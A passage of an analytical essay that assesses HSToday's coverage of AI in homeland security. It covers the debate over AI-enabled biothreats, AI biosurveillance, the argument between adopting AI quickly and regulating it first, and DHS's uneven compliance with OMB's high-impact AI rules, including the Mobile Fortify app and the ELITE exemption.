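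HSToday's contributors, so far as they take a side, agree with CSIS. The Commission's staff state that AI is increasing the threat, but give no argument that a sceptic could answer. No HSToday article presenting Mauroni's view turned up. Gerstein came closest to weighing the two sides, but on a related subject and before the current generation of AI existed. A reader who relied on HSToday would learn that some experts are worried, but little about why they are or why others disagree.

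The disagreement matters less for some policies than for others. Air filters and masks, which George and her colleagues recommend, would help against a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident as well as an attack, so the case for them doesn't depend on AI. The disagreement matters more for rules on what a language model may tell its users, because these rules prevent some research and are much less useful if Mauroni is right.

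### Using AI to detect an attack

DHS also hopes to use AI for biosurveillance, which means watching for early signs of an outbreak or a biological attack. *DHS Eyes AI-Driven Biosurveillance to Strengthen Early Warning and Threat Detection* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported in June that the department had asked companies what they could offer, with the World Cup and other large events in mind. The request did not involve a purchase, so it was unlikely to lead to a working system in time for the tournament. FedScoop also covered the request and quoted Ashley Grant, a DHS biodefense adviser, who said that AI and biotechnology had made it easier to develop biological agents that could devastate crops and livestock.

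A system of this kind typically learns the normal pattern of some measurement, such as hospital visits or traces of disease in wastewater, and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. False alarms are the main difficulty. If a system monitored 100 places and wrongly raised an alarm at each on one day in a thousand, officials would face about 36 false alarms a year and might be slow to believe a real one. A World Cup makes false alarms harder to avoid because so many visitors change what is normal.

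Judging by its headlines, HSToday has covered detection mainly through announcements. It listed a meeting of advisers to BioWatch, DHS's network of air samplers in American cities, in about 2022, and the launch of a surveillance pilot at Pittsburgh's airport in about 2023. No HSToday article on the 2026 request turned up. GTSC's members include the kind of company that might respond to that request, so the site has both a commercial and a public reason to cover detection. Its readers would gain more from an independent account of how often these systems work than from announcements.

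Harvard's Belfer Center supports more use of AI in detection, arguing that health officials often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. It also warns that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse, and that excessive regulation could slow American medicine and AI. Gerstein similarly warned HSToday's readers that too many rules on amateur biology would stifle discovery and too few would make accidents more likely.

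## Whether government should adopt AI faster or regulate it first

HSToday's contributors largely agree that criminals and hostile states will use AI, but they disagree about how quickly the government should adopt it. Some fear that caution will leave agencies behind their attackers. Others expect badly controlled AI to harm people unless the government regulates it first.

### The case for speed

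The earliest of these arguments is a perspective piece, *Artificial Intelligence Is Risky, but Federal Agencies Need It to Get Ahead*. It probably dates from mid-2018, because HSToday listed it beside news of RoboCup 2018, a robotics competition. The piece argues that inaction is the biggest risk of AI, and that long debates about whether AI is appropriate merely move the danger from officials to soldiers.

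The author did want some regulation, but of results rather than methods. For example, the government should reject a network security tool that collects data a thief could easily steal, however its makers built it. The author also advised agencies to choose products that already meet federal security standards, which is prudent but favours established suppliers that have paid for certification. The savings predicted in HSToday ran from $3.3 billion, if AI made tasks 20 percent faster, to $41.1 billion, if it doubled their speed, a range wide enough to suggest that nobody knew how much AI would save.

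Donna Roy made a more careful argument in Homeland Security Today's 2024 forecast, worrying that the United States would adopt AI too slowly to keep up with attackers "operating under less careful rules." Very prescriptive guidance can make it impossible for state agencies and companies to comply and still innovate, while vague guidance can leave them unable to decide in time. Roy did not oppose President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and hoped its deadlines for agencies to build safeguards would push them to plan and adopt sooner.

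Two years later, Bob Kolasky wrote in Homeland Security Today that security agencies are in a technological contest and must be as good at adopting new tools as their adversaries are at turning them into weapons. He did not name any AI system that an agency should adopt.

The premise is sound. The Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) found that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks, and that defenders can use it to search code for flaws and sift network traffic. But one of the report's examples complicates the argument, because the victims could have prevented much of the attack without AI. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to run a widespread attack, but got in with stolen passwords, on devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

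Old technology also causes harm. Wilkinson reported in *'Atrocious' tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx* (2026) on an audit of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found that poor tools had hurt ICE's drug investigations. ICE had spent millions developing those tools, so spending on new technology is not enough.

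A bigger problem is that attackers' use of AI justifies only some of DHS's own uses of it. The trade site MeriTalk counted 209 active AI uses at DHS in January 2026, 86 of them for law enforcement. A face-recognition app may help an immigration officer, but the people the officer scans on the street are generally not using AI against DHS. The case for adopting AI quickly is much stronger for defending computer networks, and perhaps for detecting forged identities.

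### The case for rules

Antonio Villafana, a former DHS technology official, predicted the opposite in the 2024 forecast. Villafana wrote that without effective oversight, AI that lacks ethical controls and privacy protections will spread to every field, with discriminatory and possibly economically devastating effects. Villafana would start by regulating the software supply chain, meaning the outside code and components in a program. That would protect agencies from their suppliers but do less for people misjudged by an agency's own AI.

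In the same collection, Tom Cellucci, DHS's former chief commercialization officer, listed twelve measures for governments. Several would apply directly to DHS, including impact studies before anyone uses AI in criminal justice, explanations of how a system reaches its decisions, independent audits, and penalties for harm. Cellucci did not rank the measures or discuss their cost, which makes the list hard to use as a plan.

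In 2025 Cellucci wrote again in Homeland Security Today, with a broader warning about unregulated AI that covered cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, fake content, market manipulation and lost jobs. Drawing on early experience with lasers and semiconductors, Cellucci called for international safety standards. Such standards might help governments and companies that want to buy safe products, but they would do little about the malicious users Cellucci warned of, because those users would ignore them.

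Audits support Villafana and Cellucci's general worry. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined DHS's public list of its AI uses and found two in cybersecurity, one of which was not AI. The other was a tool that finds personal information so that staff don't share it unnecessarily. GAO checked the tool against 11 practices for responsible use and found that DHS had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. DHS had not recorded where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable.

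DHS had carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations by January 2025. Most of the work was writing down details such as who was responsible for the tool, how staff should test it, and how often it raised false detections. This probably did not slow the agency much.

The inspector general found wider problems that same month. Its report made 20 recommendations, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the inspector general credited DHS with appointing a chief AI officer and setting up several working groups. But DHS had no full plan for carrying out its AI strategy and no formal process for checking what it told the public about its AI. GAO had marked a similar problem as solved in October 2024, after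 DHS issued new guidance. Both findings could be right if the guidance was too recent to have changed what staff did.

Biometric Update's *DHS needs to better assess bias, privacy impact of AI surveillance* reported another GAO audit, which found that DHS's policies did not fully address the risk of bias in its surveillance technology. This is evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not prove that DHS's tools discriminate.

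### Consistent rules and usable evidence

Patricia Cogswell took a middle position in Homeland Security Today's 2026 forecast. Cogswell wrote that for years, the lack of coherent policy on AI, cybersecurity and new kinds of aircraft had produced conflicting instructions, which slowed innovation by agencies and companies and left gaps for hostile states and criminals. Cogswell saw growing agreement on principles such as safety and transparency, but thought AI rules were perhaps the most fragmented of the three. The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties on high-risk systems, whereas the United States prefers standards from its National Institute of Standards and Technology.

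Doug Cook wants police to use AI to spot deepfakes, map criminal networks and review digital evidence faster, under clear standards that protect the evidence and public trust. Such standards matter in practice because a defence lawyer can challenge a match that investigators cannot explain. An agency that adopts AI carelessly may therefore secure fewer convictions even if it finds more suspects. Cook did not say what the standards should be. In the same forecast, Daniel Odom was more specific about drones, asking for data retention policies and strict warrant requirements for non-emergency surveillance.

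Roy, Kolasky and the 2018 author thought delay was the greater danger, while Villafana and Cellucci worried more about error. They also differed on who should set the limits. The 2018 author trusted companies to regulate themselves and wanted the government to test the results. Roy accepted rules from the White House but wanted officials who were comfortable balancing risks themselves. Cellucci wanted regulators who could investigate and punish.

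Much of the disagreement depends on what the AI is used for. A tool that looks for flaws in an agency's own software can raise many false alarms before anyone gets hurt, and delaying its use leaves real flaws unfixed. But if a tool helps an officer decide whom to detain, its first mistake can hurt someone.

### The 2023 order and its replacement

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, but the push for federal agencies to adopt AI continued. In TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, noted that three administrations in a row had worked to expand agencies' use of AI.

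Many of the safeguards also survived under new names. The main rules for DHS's own AI now come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB issued its current memo, M-25-21, in April 2025, and it appears to still be in force in December 2026. Under Trump, OMB requires extra care with "high-impact" uses of AI, a category that replaced the Biden-era one of AI that affected people's rights or safety.

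An agency first lists its AI uses in a public inventory. An order from Trump's first term created this duty, and Congress later wrote it into law. The agency then decides which uses are high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. OMB presumes that many uses in law enforcement and biometrics (identifying people by face, fingerprint or other physical features) are high-impact, but the agency's own officials can decide otherwise.

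For each high-impact use, the agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its likely effects, train staff, monitor for harm and give people a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not meet these requirements by April 3, 2026. Small, short pilots are exempt.

### How DHS has applied the rules

There is little sign that these rules have slowed DHS's adoption of AI. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* reports that the department's inventory of AI uses grew from 67 in 2023 to 158 active uses in the next edition. By January 2026 it listed more than 200. Some of that growth may come from fuller reporting, but FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that ICE alone had added 25 uses since the previous summer.

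DHS put at least one AI tool into use long before it had finished the safeguards. In May 2025, ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. In January 2026, ICE still had no finished impact assessment, no appeal process and no fail-safe to limit serious harm. The app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and officers have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

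DHS has had encouraging results with face recognition elsewhere. Its face-based identity checks, such as those on travellers at ports of entry, worked over 99 percent of the time on average, according to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*. These results are weaker evidence about Mobile Fortify, because a traveller at a port usually stands still in front of a fixed camera, and an officer can look at the passport if the match fails. On the street, the photograph is likely to be worse, and a mistake could end in detention.

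A hurried deployment can also hurt the agency itself. In January 2026 ICE began using a tool that scored job applicants' resumes with OpenAI's GPT-4, although testing was incomplete. Around the same time, NBC News reported that an error in an AI resume tool had sent ICE recruits to offices without training. It is unclear whether this was the same tool. ICE had retired the GPT-4 tool by July.

DHS published its revised inventory that month, more than three months after OMB's deadline. The inventory filled in most of the missing safeguards, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found odd changes. CBP decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the safeguards it had described. ICE moved its licence plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status,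 which can exempt it from the requirements. TSA moved a screening tool up to high-impact, but wrote that an appeal process was "not applicable". Cogswell was writing about conflicts between countries and sectors, but DHS seems to apply even a single memo inconsistently.

The largest loophole is that DHS judges its own tools. In January it classed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact and exempted another 46 that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, Palantir software that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that ELITE produces only address data, which are not a principal basis for any decision. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, called this kind of defence a fallacy. DHS avoids the stricter category by pointing out that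 a human reviews the AI's output, but the output can influence the human. If software selects the addresses an officer sees, it has already narrowed the officer's decision. Cellucci's proposal for independent audits addresses this problem better than anything the advocates of faster adoption suggest.

Outside reviewers disagree about how well DHS has complied. GAO concluded in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. The reviewers may disagree partly because they checked different things, since an agency can complete every field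 in an inventory and still reveal little about whether a tool works.

Privacy is another weakness. In September 2026 the inspector general reported a "significant weakness" in how TSA's face-recognition technology protects passengers' data, according to Cope and Ladun's *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (2026). The details are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weakness is.

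On this record, Villafana's fear looks better founded than Roy's, at least for law enforcement. DHS has adopted AI quickly under both presidents and has mainly struggled to finish the safeguards on time. Nobody knows how much faster it would have adopted AI without them, and the inventory is a poor measure of whether DHS's cyber defences are keeping up with attackers.

### HSToday's news on agency AI

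HSToday's news items on government AI include both project launches and criticism. In a sample of four items about AI at DHS, the two from mid-2018 are, judging by their headlines, about a $200,000 contract for a machine-learning prototype and a DHS test of face and iris recognition. The other two report on a February 2024 audit by GAO and a January 2025 audit by the inspector general. None of the four is about a complaint from a traveller, an immigrant or a civil liberties group. The sample is tiny and ends in early 2025, so it cannot show whether HSToday covered the objections to Mobile Fortify.

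HSToday's coverage of both audits was accurate but thin. Its article on GAO's audit closely follows GAO's own summary and quotes no outside expert. Seldon's *OIG: DHS Advances AI Governance but Gaps in Oversight and Compliance Remain* includes the inspector general's warnings about privacy and civil rights but does not mention face recognition. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* treats face recognition as one of the audit's main concerns, because weak oversight raises the risk of misidentifying people in immigration cases.

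HSToday is owned by government suppliers, but it does print some bad news about government purchases. *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems* reported that TSA had installed 300 baggage scanners that did not process bags fast enough, and that it risked spending over $700 million more on machines that might never fully meet its needs. The story is not about AI, but it was probably unwelcome to companies that sell such equipment.

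The small staff's reliance on official documents may explain the pattern better than the owner's interests do. Contracts and audits are announced publicly, and an editor can summarize an announcement in an hour, while covering a wrongful stop at an airport usually requires a reporter to find the person and check the story. Ownership could still matter, because suppliers want contract news and have less reason to pay for such reporting. Four items are too few to distinguish between these explanations.
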